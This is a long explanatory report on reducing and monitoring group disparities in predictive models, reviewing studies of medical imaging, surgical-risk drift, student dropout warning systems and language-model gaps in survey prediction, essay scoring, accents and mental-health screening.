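Developers can sometimes narrow a gap without any special method. Training usually produces several models with about the same overall accuracy, and these can make their mistakes about different people. Imagine two models that each make 100 mistakes about 1,000 pupils:

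| | Mistakes about 900 pupils in School A | Mistakes about 100 pupils in School B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 30 | 92.2% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 88 | 12 | 90.2% | 88% |

Choosing Model 2 leaves overall accuracy unchanged, raises School B's accuracy by 18 points and lowers School A's by 2. If two models make the same total number of mistakes, the one that makes fewer about one group must make more about others, but a large group's accuracy may fall only slightly as a result.

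*Evaluating and Reducing Subgroup Disparity in AI Models* (Libin, Treitler and colleagues, 2024) shows how much results for small groups can vary. The researchers used survey data on 9,935 American children to predict who had tested positive for COVID-19. They trained five types of model on ten random splits of the data, making 50 models. The types' average AUCs were close, at 0.63 or 0.64 for four of them and 0.58 for the fifth.

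The researchers then compared each model's overall AUC with its AUC in 12 small groups, such as Black children and children with asthma. Group AUCs ranged from 0.41 below the overall AUC to 0.29 above it. The group AUC was lower in 50.7% of comparisons. Libin and colleagues call this prevalent disparity, but it is about what chance would produce. The average difference was 0.01.

Much of this variation must be due to chance, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Each test set had about 990 children, of whom only about 25 were Native American, and perhaps six or seven of those had tested positive. The ten splits also had different test sets, so a model could look better for a group only because it was tested on easier cases. The study is a good reason to compare several models by group, but it doesn't show that the model with the smallest gap would keep that advantage.

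A safer procedure is to set a limit in advance on how much overall accuracy to give up, such as 0.01 of AUC, and compare all models within that limit on the same validation data. Developers then choose the model that is most accurate for its worst-served group and confirm the result on new cases. Choosing among models may not be enough. In the Kansas programme, every unadjusted model that Rodolfa and colleagues examined had a significant gap between White people and others, so the researchers still needed separate cut-offs.

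### Do narrowed gaps stay narrow at new hospitals?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, carried out the most extensive of these tests. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five other methods, including resampling and group DRO. The models looked for three conditions (fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart) or for X-rays with no finding. The researchers then tested them on five other collections:

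| Collection | Place | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 |

On new images from Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that a model with ordinary training missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and some other methods could close this gap with a similar AUC. However, in the no-finding task, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as the conflict between these criteria would suggest.

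Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC at the other hospitals, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues checked 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between the gaps was positive but weak. However, the correlation was 0.98 for the combination of age and fluid around the lungs.

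A gap can change because the move affects one group more than another:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

One model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women as healthy only 0.1 percentage points more often than sick men. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Removing the original gap could not have prevented the increase.

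Yang and colleagues also tested how to use data from the original hospital to choose a model that would have small gaps elsewhere. They considered only models with nearly the best overall AUC and compared eight ways of choosing among them, across 42 combinations of new collection, diagnosis and characteristic. Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest original gap. The training method that did best on average penalises a network if a second network can predict the patient's group from the first network's representation.

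This makes sense if models use age or race as a shortcut, because the link between such a characteristic and a disease can differ between hospitals. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value for the comparison of the two strategies is below 10⁻⁹⁰, which 42 combinations could not produce. It seems to come from counting 1,000 bootstrap samples as separate observations. Removing information about the group would be a mistake where it is medically relevant to the diagnosis, as sex is for breast cancer.

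Later work has not solved the problem. *FairGen* (2026) used synthetic images to balance the training data and tested its models on three outside collections. The models stayed accurate, but the method was better on some fairness measures and worse on others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a larger pretrained model on five chest X-ray collections from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists.

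Most developers don't check whether a gain lasts in new settings. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at a new centre, where accuracy typically fell by 6 points. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points. No study followed a remedy forward in time to see whether it worked.

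### Gaps can also change over time

Even a model used in the same setting can develop a gap as patients, records and treatment change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, then checked them every three months from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

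Gaps shifted during those ten years. The researchers also tested an automatic system that recalibrated a model whenever its predictions became less reliable across all patients. It updated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. These updates affected overall performance more than they affected the gaps. When a gap had begun to drift, an update sometimes restored the earlier balance and sometimes made the gap worse. An update could also widen a gap that had been stable.

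Adapting a pretrained model to local data carries a similar risk. When Zhang and colleagues adapted eight models, overall AUC rose in all of them, but the gap in true positive rates between groups widened in seven.

### What to monitor after deployment

*Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of models that predict a dangerous reaction to infection, recommends tracking how well a deployed model ranks patients and how well calibrated it is. If either measure falls below an agreed level, staff should retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Davis and colleagues' results show that developers need to do this for each group as well as overall. For a dropout model, a school could track:

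| Measure for each group | What a change could mean | When the school can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pupils and share with missing records | The intake or record-keeping has changed | Immediately |
| Share of pupils flagged | Pupils or their scores have changed | Immediately |
| Help that flagged pupils receive | Flags no longer lead to support | During the year |
| Predicted and actual dropout rates | Risks have become too high or too low | Once outcomes are known |
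| True and false positive rates | The model misses more pupils or raises more false alarms | Once outcomes are known |
| AUC | The model ranks pupils less well | Once outcomes are known |

The early measures matter because outcomes can take years. These measures can also reveal sudden changes. Davis and colleagues cite a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis model after the model's alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. A school waiting for graduation results can use an earlier outcome, such as whether pupils return the following autumn.

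Successful help makes the later measures harder to interpret. If a flagged pupil gets a tutor and graduates, the warning counts as a false positive even if it was right. A school that helps one group more effectively than another could therefore create an apparent gap in false positive rates. Recording who received help makes this easier to recognise, but measuring the effect of that help requires a comparison with similar pupils who didn't receive it.

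A group's measured accuracy can also change by chance. If 40 pupils in a group drop out each year and the model catches 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate is 15 points. Combining four years of data halves the margin, but a real decline could then go unnoticed for longer. Checking many groups every term will also produce false alarms, so it makes sense to check a warning against the records and another term's data before acting on it, unless the change is large enough to put pupils at immediate risk.

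Before replacing a model, developers should run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and compare the errors for each group. They should also keep the old version so they can go back to it if the new one works less well for some pupils.

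## What happened when these methods were tried on students?

Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from medicine and image recognition, but education researchers have tried many of them on the records of past students. The researchers already knew these students' results, so none of the corrected models was used to decide who got help.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Early warning systems don't decide who gets help. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024), for example, describes its model as a first check that shows which at-risk students need closer examination.

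The uncertain estimate mentioned earlier suggests that Wisconsin's high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. If that is right, failing to label 100 similar pupils would mean about five fewer graduates.

A false alarm can stigmatize a student, and it also takes up staff time. In an example from McConvey and colleagues, a college has 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. If the system flags 15% of the students, each adviser has 30 to contact. If it flags half, each has 100, and advisers can no longer use the list to decide whom to contact first.

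There is limited evidence that the warnings themselves help. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 American schools with about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in this trial. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

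### When a college can't retrain the model

Colleges often buy warning systems under contracts that prevent them from inspecting or changing the model. They still have the risk scores, their students' recorded groups and past outcomes. With these, a college can move the cut-off, recalibrate the scores for each group or change some students' predictions. It can also change the data it feeds into the model, but it can't foresee how the scores will change.

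McConvey and colleagues tested six corrections on their replica of the Ontario college's system, as if they had no access to its inner workings. The replica used only what the college knew when a student enrolled. They trained it on half of the 168,550 records, used a quarter to set up the corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138.

Before trying any of the six methods, McConvey and colleagues calibrated the scores, a routine step that made the system miss more students. Among students who did not complete their programme, the share it missed rose from 48% to 56% for women and from 32% to 41% for men. The researchers had balanced the outcomes in the training data, which inflates risk scores, so calibration probably lowered many students' scores below the cut-off for a warning. The gap between international and domestic students grew from 4 to 12.5 points, although the researchers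 say it widened only slightly.

They then applied each correction separately for gender, age and residency. These are the shares of non-completing students that the system missed:

| Correction | Women | Men | Under 25 | Over 35 | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 56% | 41% | 43% | 67% | 44% | 56% |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 61% | 45% | 49% | 71% | 50% | 56% |
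| Separate recalibration for each group | 56% | 41% | 43% | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Change borderline predictions | 50% | 34% | 36% | 63% | 38% | 58% |
| Change predictions with high "bias scores" | 84% | 73% | 43% | 67% | 44% | 55% |
| Change predictions that a second model finds biased | 56% | 41% | 43% | 67% | 44% | 77% |
| Flag half of every group | 12% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 16% | 9% |

Separate recalibration changed no predictions for gender or residency. The bias-score method changed 4,842 predictions when applied to gender, and it almost closed the gap in wrongful flags. Among students who went on to complete, the share wrongly flagged fell from 3.4% to 0.2% for women and from 6.9% to 0.5% for men. However, the method achieved this by flagging hardly anyone, so the system missed most of the students who needed help. The gap in missed students also shrank, from 15.5 to 10.3 points, because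 the share missed rose more for men than for women. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard improve while students are no better served.

Two corrections made the system miss more international students. Both methods favour a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. They changed some of its members' predictions from failure to success, which these methods treat as the favourable result. But in a warning system, nobody offers help to a student who is predicted to succeed.

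McConvey and colleagues also tried favouring domestic students, the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The borderline method then missed 50% of the domestic students who didn't complete, up from 44%, and the second-model method changed nothing. This kind of correction favours a group by giving it fewer warnings, so choosing a different group to favour can't fix it.

The same assumption explains why the borderline method seemed to help both men and women. The smallest gender category consisted of 42 test students whose gender the college had recorded as something other than male or female, or had not recorded. The method withdrew warnings from borderline students in this category and gave warnings to borderline men and women. As a result, 10 of the category's 24 non-completing students got no warning, up from 7.

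Flagging half of every group caught most students at risk, but it also flagged 41% of the women and 37% of the men who completed. No college could advise half its students. But the researchers chose the 50% target, and a lower one would have produced a more realistic list. They also didn't test separate cut-offs for each group that equalise the share of at-risk students missed while keeping the number of warnings fixed. Rodolfa and colleagues did this for dropout prevention in El Salvador with little loss of accuracy. A college that has only the scores may have better options than these six.

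The results come from one college and a replica of the real system, and nobody could compare the replica's predictions with the real system's. McConvey and colleagues want colleges to negotiate contracts that guarantee information about the training data, regular audits and the right to have the model retrained.

### Two studies of course results

Two studies in the *Journal of Learning Analytics* trained their own models, which gave them more choice of remedies. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, looked for the earliest point in a course at which a model could identify at-risk students fairly. They studied 215 students taking Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a course that can earn college credit, at seven Indiana high schools. Students counted as at risk if they scored below 3 out of 5 in the final exam. These are the average results of four types of model:

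| Information used | Accuracy | At-risk students found |
|---|---|---|
| Background, such as gender, race and earlier maths classes | 64% | 38% |
| The same plus the first assignment, in November | 65% | 32% |
| The same plus the second assignment, in December | 67% | 42% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend acting after the first assignment, when the average differences between racial groups were smallest and all below the paper's limit of 0.20. But at that point the models missed two thirds of the at-risk students. Judging from the published figures, about a third of all students were at risk, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about 67% accurate. Only about 25 students were neither White nor Asian, which would put about six of them in the test set, too few for a reliable comparison by race.

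Cheng and colleagues then added copies of students from the smaller racial group. Accuracy rose sharply, but so did the difference between the groups in how many students the models flagged. The rise in accuracy may not be real, because they seem to have copied the students before splitting the data into training and test sets. Each of the 25 students would then appear seven or eight times on average, and nearly every one in the test set would have a copy in the training data.

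Adjusting the cut-offs afterwards reduced the difference in flagging, and leaving out race changed little. Cheng and colleagues tested these changes for significance by comparing the four types of model. That shows whether the models give similar results, but not whether those results would hold for another year's students.

Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, had far more data, from 25,690 Open University students. Their logistic regression was 75% accurate and identified 70% of the students who failed or withdrew. They tried four corrections for gender, age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation:

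- **Reweighting** the training examples.
- **Leaving out** the group.
- **Adjusting the features** until their distributions matched across groups.
- **Adjusting the finished model's probabilities** to equalise error rates.

The first three methods generally kept the gaps small with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting the probabilities worked for gender, but for age and deprivation it lowered accuracy and left a larger gap than the other methods did. Adjusting the features worked best for gender, age and disability, and leaving out the group worked best for deprivation.

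Opoku and colleagues want the model to find at-risk students equally well in every group, but their main measure doesn't test this. It compares how often the model correctly predicts success among students who passed, so a gap means the model wrongly flags passing students as at risk more often in one group than in another. A correction could close that gap while the model still missed more failing students in one group. The model also uses totals, such as clicks on course materials, that seem to cover the whole course, so a tutor who needs a warning in the first few weeks wouldn't have them yet.

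### Equal accuracy with unequal mistakes

An older study shows most clearly why schools should look at both kinds of mistake. Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, predicted whether American ninth-graders would be in the top or bottom half in maths. Their main data came from a national survey of more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools. The model did not use race, and its accuracy was the same for both groups they compared:

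| | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic and Native American students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Bottom-half students predicted to be in the top half | 30% | 18% |
| Top-half students predicted to be in the bottom half | 21% | 37% |

If a school used these predictions to fill an advanced maths class, 37% of the strong Black, Hispanic and Native American students would lose a place they could have used. Weaker White and Asian students would get a place more often than weaker students from the other groups. A mistaken prediction of success would give these students an opportunity, which it would not do in a warning system.

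Part of the gap came from different base rates, since 57% of the White and Asian students and 38% of the others were in the top half. When Jeong and colleagues made the base rates equal by dropping some lower-scoring students from the second group, the gap in underestimated students fell from 16 to 11 points. Removing the five features that best revealed race, such as family income and first language, had about the same effect.

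They also varied the second group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. Each group's accuracy changed by no more than about 5 points, but the share of strong students whom the model underestimated rose from about 20% to 50%. The ROC curves for all these mixtures were nearly the same, so changing the mixture had much the same effect as moving the cut-off. This is because a model trained on fewer high scorers predicts high scores less often.

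The gaps in error rates between groups were smallest when the training data included only White and Asian students, though the advantage was slight in the national survey. Jeong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller data set from ten private middle schools. This is a weak reason to leave anyone out of the training data, because a school could get much the same effect by lowering the cut-off.

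Jeong and colleagues then compared five existing fairness methods. Some that used race only during training narrowed the gaps considerably with little loss of accuracy. Only methods that also used a student's race to make the prediction brought the differences in both kinds of mistake close to zero. One of these, equalised odds, reduced accuracy considerably. A public school that used any method of this second type would also face the legal risks described earlier.

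### When fairer figures come from a useless model

In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch (2022) used Texas test data from more than 5 million students to predict who would pass. They combined three types of model with four corrections and reported that the corrections improved fairness measures by 22% on average.

The models predicted poorly even before correction, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62. After correction, seven of the 12 combinations had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and the other five reached only 0.51 to 0.53. A school could not use any of these models to decide who needs help, however small the gaps between groups were.

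The average also combines opposite results for different models. Reweighting greatly reduced the gaps for the two models built from decision trees, but it made every measure of unfairness worse for logistic regression, as did both corrections based on equalised odds.

Stinar and Bosch were also concerned about how the corrections changed the records. One method altered the data so that nobody could tell which group a student belonged to, and it changed some records from "female" to "Asian". The equalised-odds methods switched students' predicted results between pass and fail. The correction itself could therefore cause help to go to the wrong students.

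### Should a dropout model know gender and race?

*Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (Pan and Zhang, 2024) tested the simplest remedy, leaving out students' gender and race. It used the same national survey as Jeong and colleagues. Of the 17,332 students with a known outcome, 2,714 had dropped out at some point. Pan and Zhang trained five types of model on information from the start of ninth grade, with and without those two characteristics.

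Leaving out gender and race made little difference to accuracy for most models. The neural network found 72% of the dropouts with gender and race and 74% without them, and its AUC was 0.79 both times. Logistic regression improved without them, finding 60% of the dropouts instead of 49%. More information shouldn't normally hurt a simple model this much with so many students, so the cause may be how the model was trained. The training data included artificial dropouts made by blending real ones, and blending may work badly for categories such as race.

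To check fairness, they compared students with similar family backgrounds, maths results and engagement at school, and tested whether the model flagged one group more often than another. The results for the neural network depended on the cut-off:

| Comparison | With gender and race | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | No significant difference | Difference at cut-offs from 0.48 to 0.63 |
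| Black and White students | Difference at cut-offs below about 0.51 | Almost none |
| Asian and White students | Difference at cut-offs from 0.35 to 0.80 | Almost none |

Removing both characteristics reduced one kind of difference but created another. Pan and Zhang suggest that a school should choose between the models based on which differences concern it most, and stay within the range of cut-offs where the tests found no differences.

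That advice needs some care because the tests compare how often the model flags students, not how often it is wrong about them. If boys drop out more often than girls with similar backgrounds and results, an accurate model should flag boys more often, and the tests would count that as bias. The tests could also find no significant differences across a range of cut-offs only because the test data included too few students.

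### Did Wisconsin need to predict individuals?

Perdomo and colleagues asked whether schools need individual risk scores at all. They trained two models on about 160,000 Wisconsin eighth-graders. One used all the available features. The other used only facts about a pupil's school and district, such as average maths scores and median income. DEWS, the state's warning system, labelled about 11% of pupils high risk, so they compared the 11% with the highest predicted risk under each model, out of about 40,000 other pupils:

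| | All features | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

The individual model identified pupils at somewhat higher risk than the school-based list did, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting help. If tutoring adds 5 points to a pupil's chance of graduating, it adds 5 points whether that chance was 61% or 68%. Help is wasted only on pupils who are almost certain to graduate, and nobody on the school-based list had more than an 85% chance under the individual model.

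A school-based list is also cheaper, requires no detailed personal records and can be used to direct money to measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues kept the same conclusion in the version of the study published at a conference in June 2025.

Their argument depends on help raising every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of points. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, it would raise the graduation rate by 4.9 points among pupils on the individual list and by 4 points among those on the school-based list, so individual prediction would have some value. Wisconsin's records don't show which assumption is right. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on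 the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils received.

A school-based list also misses struggling pupils at strong schools, because everyone in the same district gets the same score. The shared score does prevent the model from ranking one pupil above another because of race or gender. About 10% of the test pupils were not on the school-based list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect these pupils' schools would have more time to help them. They also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, where rich and poor pupils mostly live in different districts.

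### Which results repeat?

Leaving out protected attributes rarely reduced accuracy much. This was true for AP Statistics, the Open University and most of the dropout models. But it did not reliably close gaps between groups. The maths model of Jeong and colleagues made very different mistakes about the two groups even though it did not use race.

Equalising error rates after training did harm more often than any other remedy. Equalised odds or a similar method reduced accuracy considerably in the maths study, produced models worse than guessing in Texas, and performed worst for age and deprivation at the Open University. In Ontario, the bias-score method, which had a similar aim, failed to identify most struggling students when applied to gender.

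Other results depended on the data and the model. Reweighting did little harm at the Open University, but in Texas it helped some models and harmed another. No correction was best for every characteristic, so a school can't simply adopt the one that did best in another study. The two studies of the national survey drew on the same students, so where they agree, they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

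The trials have a more serious limitation in common, which is how they chose their test data:

| Trial | Students | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| McConvey and colleagues | 168,550 records | A random quarter of the same college's records |
| Cheng and colleagues | 215 | A random quarter of the data from the same seven schools |
| Opoku and colleagues | 25,690 | Each tenth of the same data in turn |
| Jeong and colleagues | About 20,000 and 3,000 | Random parts of the same two data sets |
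| Stinar and Bosch | Over 5 million | Each fifth of the same data in turn |
| Pan and Zhang | 17,332 | A random fifth of the same survey |
| Perdomo and colleagues, evaluating DEWS | About 215,000 | Four later cohorts |

None of these seven trials was designed to test a model on schools missing from its training data. Small districts particularly need such a test because, as *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* points out, they may have to use other districts' records to train a model at all.

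Only the Wisconsin evaluation used later cohorts. It compared the scores DEWS gave eighth-graders with whether they eventually graduated. Early work on the system had estimated an AUC of 0.86, but the AUC for these cohorts was 0.80. DEWS included none of the corrections the other six trials tested, so the evaluation can't show whether a gap narrowed by those corrections would have stayed narrow.

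## Do large language models show the same gaps?

Most of the models discussed so far learned one task from examples collected for it. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text and can then attempt almost any prediction. A teacher can paste in an essay and ask for a score, or a researcher can describe a person and ask how that person voted. The description and the question together are called the prompt.

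Gaps between groups can have the same causes in large language models as in other models, but users have a much harder time identifying those causes. Companies rarely disclose what text they trained a model on, so users usually can't count a group's examples, remove some to see whether the error rises, or give them more weight. The training text may also include the answers to a test, or news reports about the election the model is supposed to predict. Users can still compare errors between groups, because that requires only the predictions, outcomes and group labels.

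The models named in the studies below came out between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The results therefore show what kinds of gap can occur, but not how large the gaps are in models from the second half of 2026.

### Predicting survey answers

Some researchers hope that language models can partly replace surveys. Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025), in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, tested this in Chile and the United States with four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-13b and Mistral 0.2. The prompt listed facts about a real survey respondent, such as age, gender, education, religion and party, and asked how that person had voted or what they thought about abortion. Llama-13b did best overall. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the prompt included political facts, such as the person's party and ideology:

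| Prediction | Facts in the prompt | United States | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote | All | 88% | 69% |
| Presidential vote | All but political ones | 61% | 54% |
| View on abortion | All | 63% | 51% |
| View on abortion | All but political ones | 50% | 47% |

Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap between the countries to training text that is mostly about the United States. But the gap in predicting votes shrinks from 19 points to 7 without the political facts, so much of it may arise because party and ideology predict Americans' votes better than Chileans'. Llama-13b may also have less information about what Chilean parties stand for, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

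The researchers tried to separate them by comparing each language model with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They treated the forest's accuracy as the highest achievable with these data, but they tested it on the same people it had learned from, so it could memorise many of their answers. It was 97% accurate on abortion in Chile and 70% in the United States, a difference that probably reflects memorisation more than how predictable Chileans are. Testing the forest on people it had not seen would have given a better benchmark.

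Within Chile, Llama-13b was less accurate for women in every category that the researchers compared. These are averages over three predictions (the presidential vote, abortion and a 2022 referendum on a new constitution):

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 74% | 64% |
| Other adults | 67% | 62% |
| Older adults | 60% | 51% |
| Low education | 62% | 58% |
| High education | 75% | 65% |

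The difference between men and women remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics. A further analysis suggests the gap was concentrated among religious people, with no clear difference between non-religious men and women. This finding about religion needs confirming on another survey, because the researchers highlighted the combinations of characteristics that were significant. In the United States, they found no overall gap between men and women, so an American test would not have revealed the Chilean one.

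*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Each model received facts about a person and predicted how satisfied that person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10.

The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary linear regression. The regression had an advantage because it had learned from about 800 people in each country. The comparison is fair for someone who already has survey data, but a language model would be most useful in a country without any. To test that use, the researchers could have left whole countries out of the regression's training data.

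The language models also made countries look too similar. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other personal characteristics, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They were too high for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, for example, and too low for Mexico and Colombia.

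Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with fewer internet users, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues see as a sign that the training text contains too little about those countries. The pattern isn't conclusive, because all the models, including the regression, made their largest errors about people with low life satisfaction, who may be more common in poorer countries. The results on income are more persuasive. Extra income goes with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries, but all four language models predicted almost the same rise everywhere, as if they were applying one rule fitted mainly to the majority.

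### Scoring essays

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, score 5,592 essays from 1 to 6. Non-native speakers of English wrote 561 of them. The researchers drew the essays from a collection of more than 25,000 by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, after leaving out unsuitable topics and setting some essays aside as examples for the prompts. The prompt included the scoring rules and three essays with scores from human raters.

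GPT-4o agreed moderately well with the human raters. Its average error was about 0.06 points larger for girls than for boys. To study first language, the researchers asked GPT-4o in a separate session to guess whether each writer was a native speaker. Among writers whose status it guessed correctly, its scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, the error was slightly smaller for non-native speakers.

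It is unclear whether GPT-4o scores pupils differently because it identifies them as non-native speakers. The essays it identified as non-native were probably those with the clearest signs of a second language, and these may be harder to score whoever wrote them. Its labels are also a crude measure of what it can identify. About 82% were correct, while labelling every essay "native" would have been correct for 90%. A better test would have GPT-4o score the same essay twice, changing only a sentence about the writer's first language.

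Two thirds of the non-native writers' essays were about distance learning, so the overall difference could partly reflect that topic. On that topic alone, the difference was 0.17 points. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether the non-native writers' scores were too high or too low, which a school would need to know before using such a system.

### Accents and writing styles

Schools use voice AI for oral reading tests, captions and language learning, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). These systems are known to misinterpret some Black speakers. A model that recognizes every word correctly could still judge speakers by how they sound.

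*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported in November on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. Unlike the essay study, this rules out differences in what people said, but it doesn't rule out differences in fluency. An English test may have good reason to reward fluency, but a lower score for the same answer is harder to defend in a job interview.

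The effect of an accent also depends on the task and the model. *VIBE* (2026) found that accents made the most difference when models gave advice and the least when they reviewed job candidates. A second set of recordings showed the same pattern but had only 24 speakers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the helpfulness gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. Responses were about equally polite across accents, so a school that checked only for rude answers would have missed the gap in helpfulness. But when another language model picked the best and worst responses from sets of answers, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English.

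Writing style can matter too. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used 100 pairs of interview questions and answers and found that language models rated answers with hedging phrases lower, even when the content was equally good. If one group hedges more than another, its members will get lower scores even though the prompt never mentions the group. A study described in Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) found that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes.

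### Screening for mental illness

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about stressful experiences. The models had to say whether each person had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or any current mental disorder. The researchers compared the answers with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all five were more accurate about depression in men than in women:

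| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87% | 82% |

With about 277 people of each sex, chance could explain either of the five-point gaps but not the larger ones. But the five results aren't independent, because all the models assessed the same people.

Different rates of depression among men and women could explain part of the gap. Only 15% of the participants had depression, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would have been 85% accurate, almost matching GPT-4.1 mini's 86%. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women. If 10% of the men and 19% of the women in this sample had it, answering "no" every time would be 90% accurate for men and 81% for women, very close to GPT-4.1 mini's results. A clinic would need to compare true positive rates to find out whether a model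 misses a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men.

Accuracy did not vary consistently with age, though only 40 participants were 65 or over. Differences by race depended on the model. GPT-4.1 mini was 71% accurate at detecting anxiety disorders for both White and non-White participants, while the newer GPT-5 mini was 69% accurate for White participants and 56% for non-White participants. The gap comes from one of 20 comparisons by race, so it could be partly chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that an upgrade will keep accuracy even across groups.

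Zhu and colleagues also examined GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. When the model missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation often listed symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping or had support from others. A group whose members talk more about coping might therefore get fewer correct diagnoses, though the researchers didn't test this. Such explanations also don't reliably show how a model reached its answer.

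### What users can still do

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. The University of Washington (2024) reported that ChatGPT was biased against CVs that implied a disability. Written instructions not to discriminate against disabled people reduced this bias for all but one of the disabilities tested. But in the Chilean study, translating the prompt into Spanish, adding background about the vote or leaving out worked examples did not consistently help.

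Adding a fact about an under-represented group to the prompt can improve a model's predictions for that group, but it can also change its predictions for others. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its errors for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell substantially, though its predictions remained too high. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence wasn't about them. The researchers chose this fact because they already knew from the survey which way the model was wrong, and someone without such data might not know what to add.

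Another experiment by the same team suggests why such side effects occur. They gave the models fake research papers claiming that one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and that another lowered it. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama then also changed their predictions for people with other habits that the researchers had described in similar words. Claude's predictions for these people changed much less.

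Users can also fine-tune some models, which means training them further on their own examples. The evidence is mixed:

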